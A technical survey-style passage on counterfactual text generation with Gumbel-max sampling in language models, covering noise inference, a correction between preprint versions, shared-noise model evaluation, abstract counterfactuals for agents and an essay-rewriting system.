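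In Llama's data, most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. This was true of both effects, though the total effect varied more from person to person. The researchers describe the effects as moderate. Comparing the median incomes of the men and the women would have missed them, because the medians were identical.

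In Ministral's data, changing a person's race changed their level of education, which the researchers scored from 1 (high school) to 5 (doctorate). American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders would have had more education on average if they had belonged to any other group, and Asian Americans would have had less. Asian Americans would also have moved from science and technology jobs towards the humanities if they had been Black. Llama gave qualitatively similar results for race.

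The samples are small. The 158 people fall into six racial categories, and each model generated only three lists, in which each entry could depend on earlier ones.

The average effects don't depend on the Gumbel-max assumption. The averaging result of Buesing and colleagues implies that one could estimate them by changing the attribute and regenerating many times with fresh noise, although reusing the same noise may take fewer samples. The claim that most people's incomes would have stayed the same or moved in one direction does depend on the assumption, because it concerns individuals. Another mechanism with the same probabilities could leave fewer incomes unchanged, and the researchers report no census test with inverse transform sampling.

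The effects also depend on the order of the attributes. Race comes after sex in each entry, so changing a fictional person's sex can change their race, and the total effect of sex on income includes any effect through race. Education comes after income, so a change in education can't explain any of the change in income. The causal model describes how the text was written, and the direct effect is direct only in that sense. In the real world, sex doesn't cause race, and education often affects income.

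Chatzi and colleagues present the results as findings about each language model's model of the world. Earlier work on counterfactual text mostly trained models to match counterfactuals written by people. Replay does not use human-written counterfactuals as a target, and the researchers warn that its output may conflict with people's shared understanding of cause and effect, which would make it unreliable for some uses. They suggest combining replay with human feedback to train models that understand causal relationships better. In an audit, though, such a conflict can be a useful finding, as when a fictional person's education depends on their race.

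## Inferring the noise behind an existing string, 2024 to 2025

The replay method used by Chatzi and colleagues needs a record of the sampling noise, which almost no existing text has. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer the noise from the text. Their algorithm takes a string and a language model and samples noise values that would have made the model generate exactly that string. It then runs an altered version of the model on the same noise.

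### Weights, hidden states and tokens

Their causal model has an equation for every part of the computation that a researcher might want to change. The variables are the weights $\theta$, the output matrix $E$ and vector $b$, a hidden state $h_t$ at each position, and a token $w_t$ at each position:

$$h_t = h_\theta(w_{<t}), \qquad w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[(E h_t + b)_w + U_t(w)\big]$$

The exogenous noise consists of one independent standard Gumbel variable $U_t(w)$ for each vocabulary token at each position. The weights have no causes inside the model, so their equations set them to constants. The model still includes them as variables because an intervention can only replace an equation that the model contains.

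Two versions of a network can now share one set of noise. Write $G(u)$ for the string that the base model produces from noise $u$, and $G'(u)$ for the string that the intervened model produces from it. Together they define a joint distribution over pairs of strings:

$$P(w, w') = P\big(G(U) = w \text{ and } G'(U) = w'\big)$$

A program can sample a string and its counterfactual without inference by drawing the noise once and running both models on it. This is enough to estimate how much an intervention changes a typical string. Counterfactuals for a particular string $w$ come from the conditional distribution $P(w' \mid w)$, so generating them requires inferring the noise that could have produced $w$.

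### Why unlimited length needs a condition

A textbook SCM has finitely many variables and no causal cycles, so there is always an order in which to compute the variables. Modeling strings of unbounded length requires infinitely many variables, and the absence of cycles then no longer guarantees a solution.

In an infinite sequence of variables $V_1, V_2, V_3, \dots$ where each one copies the next, so that $V_n = V_{n+1}$, no variable causes itself, even indirectly. But the equations don't determine the variables' values, because the chain of causes has no first variable to set them. The equations hold if every variable is 0 and also if every variable is 1.

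Ravfogel and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the causal order to be *well-founded*, meaning that every non-empty collection of variables includes at least one whose causes all lie outside the collection. The copying chain fails this requirement because the cause of each $V_n$ is another member of the chain. Text meets it because tracing any token's causes backwards eventually comes to an end. The fortieth token, for example, depends on 39 earlier tokens, some hidden states, the weights and its own noise. The sequence can still be infinite in the forward direction, and the string is whatever comes before the first end token.

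### Steering, editing and fine-tuning as interventions

Each of the common ways to change a language model replaces one or more of these equations.

Steering adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state, so the equation becomes $h_t = h_\theta(w_{<t}) + v$. The hidden state still depends on the context, unlike the variable in the dice game that the dishonest announcement fixed at 2. The theory allows both kinds of replacement.

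Knowledge editing changes selected weights, for example to alter the location the model gives for a famous building. Fine-tuning changes many or all of the weights through further training. The causal model treats all of that training as a single replacement of $\theta$ by $\theta'$. It can show how a string would have differed under the new weights, but it has no variables for the training data, so it can't attribute the difference to any training example.

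Steering the last hidden state with a vector $v$ adds $(Ev)_w$ to the logit of token $w$, the same amount in every context. The vector therefore ranks the whole vocabulary by $(Ev)_w$. By the stability argument, at the first position where the two strings differ, token $j$ can replace token $i$ only if $(Ev)_j > (Ev)_i$. If the researcher steers an earlier layer, the rest of the network transforms the shift before it reaches the logits, so the ranking varies with the context.

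The base and intervened models must share a vocabulary, since each noise value belongs to a token. Steering and editing never change the vocabulary, but developers occasionally add special tokens during fine-tuning to mark the turns of a conversation, and these added tokens have no inferred noise.

### The algorithm

Inference is much easier than it might be, because the noise at each position can be inferred separately. The base model writes the string $w$ exactly when the observed token has the largest noisy logit at every position. The observed string supplies the context for each of these comparisons, so the comparison at position $t$ involves only the noise at position $t$. The posterior is therefore a product:

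$$p(u \mid w) = \prod_t p(u_t \mid w_t, w_{<t})$$

Given the observed string, the noise values remain independent across positions but become dependent within each position, because the observed token's noisy logit must be higher than every other token's.

Ravfogel and colleagues call the inference step *hindsight Gumbel sampling*. In the corrected version of their paper, the whole procedure amounts to this:

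1. Run the base model over the observed string and keep the logits $\ell_t(w)$ for every token at every position.
2. At each position, add up $Z_t = \sum_w e^{\ell_t(w)}$ and draw a maximum $m_t$ from Gumbel($\log Z_t$).
3. Assign the maximum to the observed token by setting its noise to $u_t(w_t) = m_t - \ell_t(w_t)$.
4. For every other token, draw a uniform random number $r$ and set $u_t(w) = -\log\!\big(e^{\ell_t(w) - m_t} - \log r\big)$.
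5. Start a new string from the same prompt. Run the intervened model on the new string so far to get its logits for the next position.
6. If the observed string has a token at that position, add the inferred noise to the logits. If it doesn't, add fresh standard Gumbel noise.
7. Append the token with the largest sum, and go back to step 5 until the end token or a length limit.

Step 1 takes a single pass through the network because the text is already known, so the model can process all positions at once. Steps 2 to 4 apply the truncated sampling of Maddison and colleagues once per position. The formula in step 4 inverts the distribution function of a Gumbel variable truncated at $m_t$. Regeneration is slower because each new token changes the context for the next.

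Step 6 needs fresh noise because the observed string provides no evidence about draws that never took place. For those positions, the posterior is the same as the prior. If a counterfactual is longer than the original, its opening is therefore tied to the original draws, while the rest depends on them only through the words already written.

The end token counts as an observed token. If a 25-token sentence ended naturally, the noise inferred at position 26 favours the end token, and the counterfactual tends to stop at the same point. If a length limit cut the sentence off, no token was observed at position 26, so the noise there should be sampled afresh. Treating a cut-off string as finished would make the counterfactuals too short.

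If the intervened model is identical to the base model, the procedure returns the observed string for every draw of the noise. At the first position, the logits and noise are the same as before, so the observed token is selected again. The context for the second position is then also the same, and so on to the end token.

Many sets of noise values would have produced the same text. They differ in how wide a margin they give a token over the alternatives, so different draws can lead to different strings under a changed model. A single regenerated sentence is therefore only one example of what the original might have become, and seeing which changes are typical takes several.

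### Two draws for the same token

The colour example shows how this happens at a single position. Steering changes the probabilities of blue, green and purple from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The model named green. With the log probabilities as logits, $Z = 1$, so the maximum comes from a standard Gumbel distribution.

Here are two draws from the posterior, one with a maximum of 0.8 and the other with a maximum of −0.5:

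| Maximum | Token | Noise | Sum before steering | Sum after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Blue | −0.20 | −0.89 | −1.81 |
| 0.8 | Green | 2.00 | **0.80** | **0.80** |
| 0.8 | Purple | 0.53 | −1.08 | −0.16 |
| −0.5 | Blue | −0.60 | −1.29 | −2.21 |
| −0.5 | Green | 0.70 | **−0.50** | −0.50 |
| −0.5 | Purple | 0.84 | −0.77 | **0.15** |

In step 4, for example, a uniform draw of 0.607 gives purple a noise of 0.53. The truncation term is $e^{\log 0.2 - 0.8} = 0.09$, and $-\log 0.607$ is 0.50. They add up to 0.59, whose negative logarithm is 0.53.

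Both draws are consistent with the original output, since green has the largest sum before steering. Steering leaves green's sum unchanged and raises purple's by $\log 2.5$, or 0.92, so the output changes to purple if purple was less than 0.92 behind. Purple was 1.88 behind in the draw with the maximum at 0.8, so the model still names green, but it was 0.27 behind in the draw with the maximum at −0.5, so the output changes to purple.

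A low maximum makes a close contest more likely, because it pushes the other noisy logits up against a lower ceiling. Given a maximum of $m$, purple takes over with probability

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-0.3\,e^{-m}\right)$$

The probability that the token changes is 13% when the maximum is 0.8 and 39% when it is −0.5. Averaged over the distribution of the maximum, it is 23%, which agrees with the 77% retention probability from the exponential race.

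### How far a string is likely to survive

The retention formula also gives the chance that a whole string stays the same. As long as the regenerated text matches the original, both models see the observed context. If $S_t$ is the quantity from the retention formula at position $t$, the probability that nothing changes is

$$P(w' = w \mid w) = \prod_t \frac{1}{1 + S_t}$$

Computing this product takes one pass of each model over the observed string and no sampled noise. The result is exact, and the same terms give the probability that the first change falls at any given position. The exact value is also useful for testing code, because the share of regenerated strings that are unchanged should approach it as the number of draws grows.

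After the first change, the contexts differ, so the rest of the text has to be regenerated. The noise inferred at later positions still makes the original words more likely than they would be in a fresh continuation. Suppose a name had a probability of 0.1% in its original context and has 0.01% in the new one, while the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The name still appears at that position about 10% of the time, a thousand times as often as in a fresh continuation.

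This persistence makes the counterfactual resemble the original even where the same words no longer suit the new context. This is desirable if the name was an arbitrary choice unrelated to the intervention. It is less desirable if an earlier insertion has shifted the text, because the noise is then misaligned, as in replay, and makes the name more likely in the wrong position.

### A correction between versions

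The November 2024 preprint drew the observed token's noise from a standard Gumbel distribution, then truncated the other tokens' noisy logits to lie below the observed token's. The March 2025 version instead draws the maximum noisy logit from Gumbel($\log Z$), as in step 2 above. Subtracting the observed token's logit then gives its noise the distribution Gumbel($-\log p$), where $p$ is the token's probability.

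The November rule does not sample from the posterior because it does not account for which token was selected. A token tends to be selected when its noise is high, so observing its selection should raise our estimate of its noise, especially if the token was unlikely.

Averaging also shows the mistake. Before the output is observed, green's noise has a standard Gumbel distribution, so its posterior distributions must average to that over many runs. When green loses, its noise is lower on average, because the posterior excludes the high values that would have made it win. Its noise must therefore be higher on average when it wins. If it were standard in those runs, the overall average would be too low.

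The consequences are easiest to work out in the race. With the correct rule, the time of the first ring has an exponential distribution with rate 1. With the November rule, the observed token's clock has its ordinary waiting time, at rate $p_i$, as if nobody knew that it had rung first. The retention probability becomes

$$\int_0^\infty p_i\,e^{-p_i t}\,e^{-S t}\,dt = \frac{p_i}{p_i + S}$$

instead of $1/(1+S)$. For green, $p_i$ and $S$ are both 0.3, so the November rule keeps it 50% of the time instead of 77%. The typical maximum falls from 0.58 to −0.63, and a low maximum favours a switch, as in the second draw in the table.

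The error is small for tokens the model was nearly certain to choose and large for unlikely ones. For example, an intervention might move 1% of the probability among other tokens without changing the observed token's probability. If the observed token had a probability of 90%, both rules keep it about 99% of the time. If it had a probability of 1%, the correct rule still keeps it 99% of the time, but the November rule keeps it only half the time.

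The errors compound over a sentence. With 25 tokens that each had a probability of 10%, and the same 1% disturbance at every position, the correct rule returns the whole sentence unchanged 78% of the time, compared with 9% for the November rule. Someone who relied on the November rule would conclude that a small intervention changes almost every such sentence.

The November rule also fails to reproduce the steered model's probabilities. In the colour example, no other colour can change to blue, so the share of counterfactuals that are blue depends entirely on how often an observed blue stays blue. Under the November rule, this happens 25% of the time. Since half the original runs produced blue, 12.5% of the counterfactuals would be blue, but the steered model produces blue 20% of the time.

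An empty intervention, which leaves the model unchanged, would not have exposed the problem. Under either rule, the program places every other token below the maximum it draws, so the model returns the observed string. A better test is to generate strings with known noise, replay that noise through a changed model, and compare the results with those from inferred noise. Among runs that produced green, replaying the known noise keeps green 77% of the time, and a correct inference algorithm has to match that rate.

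The mistake makes the side effects of an intervention look larger than they are. The abstracts of the November preprint and the conference version report the same main empirical finding, that common intervention techniques have considerable unwanted side effects. How much the mistake affected the measurements behind this finding depends on the code that produced them, because code can implement the correct rule while the text describes the wrong one, or the reverse.

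### The argument from Thurstone

Correct inference under the Gumbel-max model does not justify using that model. Ravfogel and colleagues defend it partly by placing it in Thurstone's framework, where Yellott's theorem singles out the Gumbel distribution if the noise is independent and identically distributed across options.

Independence matters here. Suppose a sampler adds noise to the log-probabilities of the three colours in this way:

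- With probability 20%, it adds 10 to blue.
- With probability 30%, it adds 10 to green.
- With probability 20%, it adds 10 to purple.
- With probability 30%, it adds nothing.

A boost of 10 always decides the outcome. When the sampler adds nothing, the most probable colour wins, which is blue before steering and purple afterwards. Blue, green and purple therefore come up 50%, 30% and 20% of the time before steering and 20%, 30% and 50% afterwards, as required. But with this sampler an observed green always stays green, instead of 77% of the time. The sampler fits Thurstone's framework except that its noise values depend on one another, because at most one colour gets a boost.

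The sampler is obviously contrived to fit two distributions, and it fails on others. If the probabilities were 40%, 30% and 30%, it would name blue half the time. A sampler that has to work for all possible logits has much less freedom. Token $k$ wins exactly when $U_j - U_k < \ell_k - \ell_j$ for every other token $j$. If this happens with the softmax probability whatever the logits are, then

$$P\big(U_j - U_k < x_j \text{ for all } j \ne k\big) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-x_j}}$$

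for all real numbers $x_j$. The formula fixes the joint distribution of the differences between noise values. Both the original token and its counterfactual depend on the noise only through those differences. Any noise that satisfies this condition, independent or not, therefore gives the same counterfactuals as Gumbel noise.

There is a better argument than the one from Yellott's theorem. It doesn't require independent noise, but it does require the noise to give softmax probabilities for every combination of logits, and a particular language model can produce only some of them. The logits are a linear function of the last hidden state, which may have about 4,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens. Noise that gave softmax probabilities for all the logits the model can produce might still fail for others, and the argument doesn't rule out such noise. This gap is more serious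 for a sampler meant only for this model than for a general-purpose one. People use general-purpose samplers, so the weakness seems minor.

The serious weakness of both uniqueness arguments is the assumption that sampling means adding noise to each option and choosing the one with the largest sum. This assumption rules out inverse transform sampling from the start.

Thurstone had a reason to assume separate noise for each option, since people's impressions plausibly fluctuate and nobody could look inside the observer to check. A language model's sampler is a short program that runs after the network has computed the logits, and anyone with the code can read how it draws a token. The appeal of additive noise to psychologists studying human judgment is no evidence about what this program does. Even within psychology the assumption wasn't universal, since Luce arrived at the same probabilities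 without any noise.

There are two better reasons to prefer Gumbel-max to inverse transform sampling. Gumbel-max treats all tokens alike, whereas the results of inverse transform sampling depend on the order of the vocabulary, which is usually arbitrary. Gumbel-max also satisfies counterfactual stability for every pair of distributions. These reasons would justify adopting the Gumbel-max model as a convention even for text from a sampler that works differently, but the inferred values would not then be a record of what that sampler did.

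### When the text came from another sampler

If the original program used the Gumbel-max trick, the posterior in hindsight sampling describes the possible values of real noise that was generated but not saved. Corvelo Benz and colleagues' observation about PyTorch's default sampler suggests that much text was generated this way.

The inference also has to use the probabilities that the program sampled from. If the program lowered the temperature, step 1 must divide the logits by the same temperature. If it used top-$k$ or top-$p$ sampling, the discarded tokens couldn't have won however large their noise was. The output therefore reveals nothing about that noise, and the inference should draw it from an untruncated Gumbel distribution. Someone who finds a string on the internet will rarely know these settings.

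If the program used inverse transform sampling, it drew only one random number per position, so the 100,000 Gumbel values that the algorithm infers don't correspond to anything the program did. Using them can also give the wrong answer about what the program would have produced. With the colours in the order blue, green, purple, the program would certainly have changed an observed green to purple, but hindsight Gumbel sampling gives only a 23% chance of that.

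Beckers would presumably call this a poor objection, because the random number was never part of what anyone meant by the question. One can accept that and still choose Gumbel noise as a definition of "the same chance events". The answer for a particular sentence then depends on that definition.

Averages are more reliable than individual counterfactual strings. If the original strings were sampled from the base model by any correct method, the averaging result of Buesing and colleagues still applies. The regenerated strings are then, as a group, valid samples from the intervened model, even if pairing each one with its original is a matter of convention.

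Text written by people lacks this protection. The algorithm still runs on it, because a softmax model gives every string some probability, so some set of noise values would have produced it. But tokens with a low probability under the model need unusually large noise.

The averages are also wrong. Suppose people always write "green" in a context where the base model would do so 30% of the time. Hindsight sampling changes 23% of these to "purple" and leaves 77% as "green", whereas the steered model would write "green" only 30% of the time. The regenerated sentences show what the steered model would have written if the base model had happened to write what a person wrote. That may be good enough for making pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often the steered model would write something.

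## Comparing models, agents and student essays with shared noise, 2025 to 2026

Evaluators usually compare two language models by giving both the same questions and scoring the answers. Each score depends partly on luck, because a model that samples its text may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Corvelo Benz and colleagues reduce the role of luck by giving every model the same Gumbel noise. Replacing one model with another is then like editing the weights, since the network changes while the sampler and the noise stay the same. Evaluators run the models themselves, so they can generate the noise directly instead of inferring it.

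### Fewer samples for the same comparison

As with the treatment effects discussed earlier, sharing noise leaves the average difference in scores unchanged but affects how much the difference varies from run to run. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' scores on a question, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_A - R_B) = \mathrm{Var}(R_A) + \mathrm{Var}(R_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_A, R_B)$$

The covariance is zero when each model gets fresh noise. When the models share noise, they tend to be right or wrong together, so the covariance is positive and the variance is smaller.

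Suppose model A answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and model B 50% of the time. With fresh noise, the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. With shared noise, A is right whenever B is, because Gumbel-max maximizes agreement when there are only two outcomes. The models then differ in only 10% of runs, and the variance is 0.09. The number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the evaluator needs about 82% fewer runs with shared noise.

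For any question with a one-token answer, sharing Gumbel noise can't make the comparison less precise. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two models' probabilities and $k$ the correct token. The exponential race gives

$$P(\text{both choose } k) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max\!\left(\frac{p_j}{p_k}, \frac{q_j}{q_k}\right)}, \qquad p_k\,q_k = \frac{1}{\left(\sum_j \frac{p_j}{p_k}\right)\left(\sum_j \frac{q_j}{q_k}\right)}$$

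where the right-hand formula is the chance that both are correct with fresh noise. Multiplying out its two sums gives both $p_j/p_k$ and $q_j/q_k$ for every wrong token $j$, so the product is at least as large as the sum of the maxima. Both models are therefore correct at least as often with shared noise, and the covariance is never negative.

This argument doesn't cover longer answers, because the two models have different contexts once their outputs differ. In experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on several benchmarks, Corvelo Benz and colleagues reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. The reduction should be largest for models with similar probabilities, such as two versions of one model, because their answers match most often.

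Shared noise can't make up for a shortage of questions. If model A is better at some topics and model B at others, evaluators need more questions to tell which is better overall. For some benchmarks, evaluators may not need shared noise. Beckers notes that multiple-choice questions have so few sensible answers that repeated runs can reveal a model's output distribution. If the answer is a single token and the evaluator can see the model's probabilities, one pass through the network gives the model's exact accuracy on that question.

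Shared noise can also reduce the amount of scoring needed. When two models give identical answers, the difference in their scores is zero, so a judge doesn't need to compare them. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) develops this into a rule for deciding which answers to score. The rule also works with independent sampling, but typically reduces scoring only a little there, presumably because independent answers are rarely identical.

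The noise should be the same across models but different for each question. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested what happens when every question in one pass through a multiple-choice benchmark uses the same random seed. A draw that favours the letter B then favours it on every question whose answer comes at the same step. Qwen2.5-7B's results on different questions became correlated, and the strongest pattern mostly followed the letter of the correct answer. In 12 runs with a separate seed for each answer, the same test detected no such structure. A researcher who didn't know about the shared seed might have concluded that the questions required the same missing knowledge.

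### Win rates can reverse a ranking

Many rankings use pairwise comparisons instead of scores. A judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared and fresh noise can give different rankings when there are more than two models.

In an invented example, three models answer two yes-or-no questions, and a model wins a comparison if it is right and its opponent is wrong.

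| Model | Right on question 1 | Right on question 2 | Win rate, fresh noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 23.8% | 12.5% |

Model A ranks last with fresh noise and first with shared noise. On question 2, B beats C 20% of the time with fresh noise, although C is more accurate. These wins are due to luck, and shared noise turns all of them into ties. This effect removes more of B's wins than A's.

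In this example, counting a tie as half a win would remove the disagreement. When answers are either right or wrong, a model's wins minus its losses against an opponent equal the difference in their accuracy, whether or not the two models share noise. Judges of open-ended answers make finer distinctions, so the same correction isn't guaranteed to work. When a strong language model judged answers to prompts from the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, win rates differed between shared and fresh noise.

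Corvelo Benz and colleagues argue that evaluations should control for the models' randomness. This is convincing for average scores, where sharing noise changes only the precision, but less convincing for win rates. Someone who asks two chatbots the same question gets answers with independent noise, so the ordinary win rate better predicts which one they will prefer. The shared-noise win rate also depends on the joint distribution of the two answers, and therefore on the choice of Gumbel-max. Inverse transform sampling could give yet another ranking from the same probabilities.

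### When the same token means something else

When two models answer the same question, the token "B" means the same thing for both, but its meaning may change when the context changes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* illustrates this with an adventure game in which a language model chooses among numbered options. The agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have done if it had met a lion, but in the lion scene option 2 is to face the animal.

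Token-level methods make the observed token more likely in the new context, so if the agent hid from the bear, they make it more likely to face the lion. The researchers propose reasoning about a high-level feature of the action instead, such as whether it was cautious. The following comparison of the two approaches uses made-up probabilities.

| Option | With the bear | With the lion | Token-level counterfactual | Abstract counterfactual |
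|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face it, 20% | Hide, 30% | 19% | 37.5% |
| 2 | Hide, 50% | Face it, 30% | 60% | 12.5% |
| 3 | Run, 30% | Run, 40% | 21% | 50% |

The token-level column comes from the Gumbel-max model. The abstract column follows these steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the observed feature. The agent was cautious, which had a probability of 80% with the bear.
2. Apply that noise to the new context, where caution has a probability of 70%. By counterfactual stability, the agent stays cautious with probability 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%.
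3. Choose an action with the resulting feature, using the agent's own probabilities in the new context. Hiding and running share the 87.5% in the ratio 3 to 4.

More generally, an action may have the feature only with some probability. Write $s'$ for the new context, $y'$ for the counterfactual feature and $a'$ for an action. The last step then uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(a' \mid y', s') = \frac{P(y' \mid s', a')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}$$

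The researchers prove that averaging over the noise behind the feature gives the agent's ordinary probabilities in the new context. The method also works with any model one can sample from, because it doesn't require inferring the noise behind the tokens.

With only two possible features, such as cautious and bold, stability determines the result, so the choice of Gumbel-max makes no difference. Stability is not enough to determine the result when there are more categories. One experiment uses 28 professions, so its answer for a particular text depends on the choice of mechanism.

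### Testing abstract counterfactuals

The researchers first tried the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games with labels for harmful or dishonest behaviour. In one scene, the agent chose option 0, which caused physical harm. In another scene, the token-level method made option 0 more likely regardless of what that option did, while the abstract method favoured the options that would also cause harm.

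The second scene also had an option 3, which the first lacked. The researchers describe its noise as undefined and set it to zero for the comparison. This choice is awkward because standard Gumbel noise is above zero 63% of the time, so a value of zero tends to put the new option at a disadvantage. Hindsight sampling over the model's full vocabulary would leave no noise undefined, because the token "3" has a probability and a noise value even when the game doesn't offer that option. If the sampler considers only the options on offer, a new option should get a fresh noise draw.

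Two larger tests used ordinary text. In one, GPT-2 XL continued 250 biographies from their first eight tokens. The researchers then steered its hidden states so that their mean and covariance in biographies of men matched those in biographies of women. In the other, they replaced the last token of a prompt taken from Reddit comments. They classified the results by profession or emotion, or by topics another language model proposed.

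| Test | Most likely category changed: abstract | Most likely category changed: token-level | Original category became more likely: abstract | Original category became more likely: token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL, profession | 4% | 40% | 98% | 59% |
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL, topic | 12% | 38% | 98% | 73% |
| Comments, GPT-2 XL, emotion | 2% | 32% | 96% | 68% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B, emotion | 5% | 37% | 97% | 67% |
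| Comments, GPT-2 XL, topic | 27% | 54% | 87% | 48% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B, topic | 41% | 67% | 75% | 47% |

The abstract method was bound to do well on these tests, because it generates the text from the original category and the tests measure whether that category stays the same. The token-level results are more informative. In the last two rows, the original topic became more likely only about half the time, as expected if the token noise carried no information about the topic. The noise did carry some information about professions and emotions.

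One biography opened with a "traditional reporter" from New Jersey who later founded a news website. In the token-level counterfactual, the subject earned a law degree, and the classifier labelled the result "attorney". The abstract counterfactual was still about a journalist. The two methods produced similar proportions of male and female pronouns, so keeping the profession the same did not undo the steering.

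The abstract version is clearly better for producing two biographies that differ only in gender. But it is a poor choice for testing whether steering gender also changes people's professions, because it makes such changes less likely.

Defenders of token-level counterfactuals can reply that this result follows from holding the sampler fixed. If the program used Gumbel-max, its noise favoured the token "2" on that run. Had the lion appeared, the same noise would still have favoured "2", and the agent might well have faced the lion. An engineer investigating what this program would have done should want that answer, even if it looks odd, because the abstract method would describe a cautious agent that the program didn't contain.

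This reply works when the program is the object of study, but not when the model stands in for something else, such as a person in a social simulation. The researchers recommend reasoning at a higher level with such uses in mind. A person who hides from a bear isn't showing a preference for the number 2, so renumbering the options shouldn't change what we conclude about that person.

### One extra word

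Inferred noise, like replayed noise, falls out of alignment when the counterfactual gains or loses a word. Suppose the original text was "She kept the old boat in the harbour", and the changed model writes "She kept the very". If each word is one token, the noise at position 5 still favours "boat", but continuing the original phrase would now put "old" there, and the noise that favoured "old" was at position 4.

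If "boat" had a probability of 5% after "the old", it needed fairly strong noise to win. Suppose it has a probability of 1% after "the very". The race gives its chance of appearing there with the inferred noise. With $p$ for its original probability and $q$ for its new one, it is at least

$$\frac{q}{q + p(1-q)}$$

which is about 17%. The chance is higher still if the other likely words are the same in both contexts, because the inferred noise puts them at a disadvantage. The sentence may therefore become "She kept the very boat in the harbour". This is fluent, and it even restores the alignment by dropping "old", but the change in meaning came from a noise value acting in the wrong place.

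Researchers who simulate epidemics have the same problem. To compare two policies, they often run the simulation once under each policy with the same stream of random numbers. If one extra person catches the disease in the second run, the program uses some of those numbers for that person's incubation and recovery, and later events get different numbers than they did in the first run. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) solves this by computing each random number from the identity of the event it belongs to, so the same event gets the same number in both runs.

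This is harder for text. A particular patient's recovery is recognisably the same event in two simulations, but it isn't obvious which word in one story corresponds to which word in another. One could tie the noise to the preceding few words instead of the position, so that the word after "boat in the" always got the same noise. A single changed word would then disturb the noise only briefly. But if a phrase appeared twice, the word after it would get the same noise both times, so the draws at different positions would no longer be independent.

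### Rewriting students' essays

The alignment problem and the question of what the noise represents both become more serious when a person wrote the original text. *Gumbel Machine* uses inferred noise to show students how they could improve their work. It tries to produce a version that would score higher but still resemble the student's original, because a model answer may be so different that the student can't see how to apply it.

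The prompt contains the scoring criteria, a target score and the student's text. The program infers noise that would have made the model write that text, changes the target score, and generates a new version with the inferred noise. A setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly the noise acts:

$$w_t = \arg\max_w\,\big[\ell_t(w) + \beta\,u_t(w)\big]$$

The researchers also simplify the inference to avoid computing the normalising constant $Z = \sum_w e^{\ell(w)}$. The steps at each position are:

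1. Find the highest logit, $\ell_{\max}$.
2. Draw the observed token's noise from a standard Gumbel distribution restricted to values that lift its noisy logit above $\ell_{\max}$.
3. Draw every other token's noise as in the original algorithm, keeping its noisy logit below the observed token's.

With $\beta = 1$ and no change to the prompt, this returns the original text. But it doesn't sample from the correct posterior. *TACC* (2026), which applies Gumbel noise to other kinds of causal models, restates the exact rule for the largest noisy logit. Under that rule, the largest noisy logit can fall below $\ell_{\max}$, because all the likely tokens may have drawn negative noise. This happens about 14% of the time if the top token has a probability of 50%.

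The size of the resulting error depends on $p_{\max}$, the probability of the most likely token. In the race, the exact rule gives the first ring an average time of 1. The simplified rule requires it to come before $1/p_{\max}$, and its average time is between about $0.42/p_{\max}$ and $0.5/p_{\max}$. Suppose an intervention moves 1% of the probability among the other tokens, so the exact rule changes the observed token about 1% of the time. The simplified rule changes it half as often if its probability was 90%, but 32% of the time if it was one of 100 equally likely tokens. The simplified rule also saves little work, since finding the highest logit takes a pass through the vocabulary, just as computing $Z$ does.

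The choice of $\beta$ matters more than this error. Multiplying the noise by $\beta$ is equivalent to sampling at temperature $\beta$. The main experiments used values of 0.1 and 0.05, which make the model choose its most likely token almost every time. A token with a probability of one in a thousand has inferred noise of about 7.5 on average, but at $\beta = 0.1$ this adds only 0.75 to its logit, far too little for it to be chosen over a likely token. Even with no change to the prompt, the program wouldn't reliably return the student's text. The rewritten essays therefore aren't string counterfactuals in the strict sense, and the noise acts more like a weak bias towards the student's wording.

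### Results with students and teachers

The researchers tested the system on two collections of student writing. CLASSE contains 4,689 summaries by American school pupils, and DREsS contains 2,279 essays by university students learning English. They measured similarity as 1 minus the normalised character-level edit distance. They measured validity as the agreement between the target score and the score from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini judge, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge's agreement with human graders on CLASSE was about 0.62, close to the 0.64 between humans.

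| Method, with Llama 3.1 8B | CLASSE similarity | CLASSE validity | DREsS similarity | DREsS validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for minimal edits | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Prompt with examples of each score | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Prompt to identify and replace phrases | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Gumbel Machine | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gumbel Machine without inferred noise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

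The last row shows that the improvement in validity comes from training. The researchers fine-tuned the model on scored student writing and then trained it to prefer texts with the requested score, while the prompting methods involved no such training. Adding the noise made the rewrites more similar to the originals. It reduced validity by almost nothing on the short summaries but by about a third on the longer essays, where misplaced noise can do more damage.

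Some of the extra similarity may come from the low temperature. The comparison switches the whole noise method on or off, so it can't separate the effect of temperature from that of shared noise. Running the system with fresh noise at the same $\beta$ would separate them.

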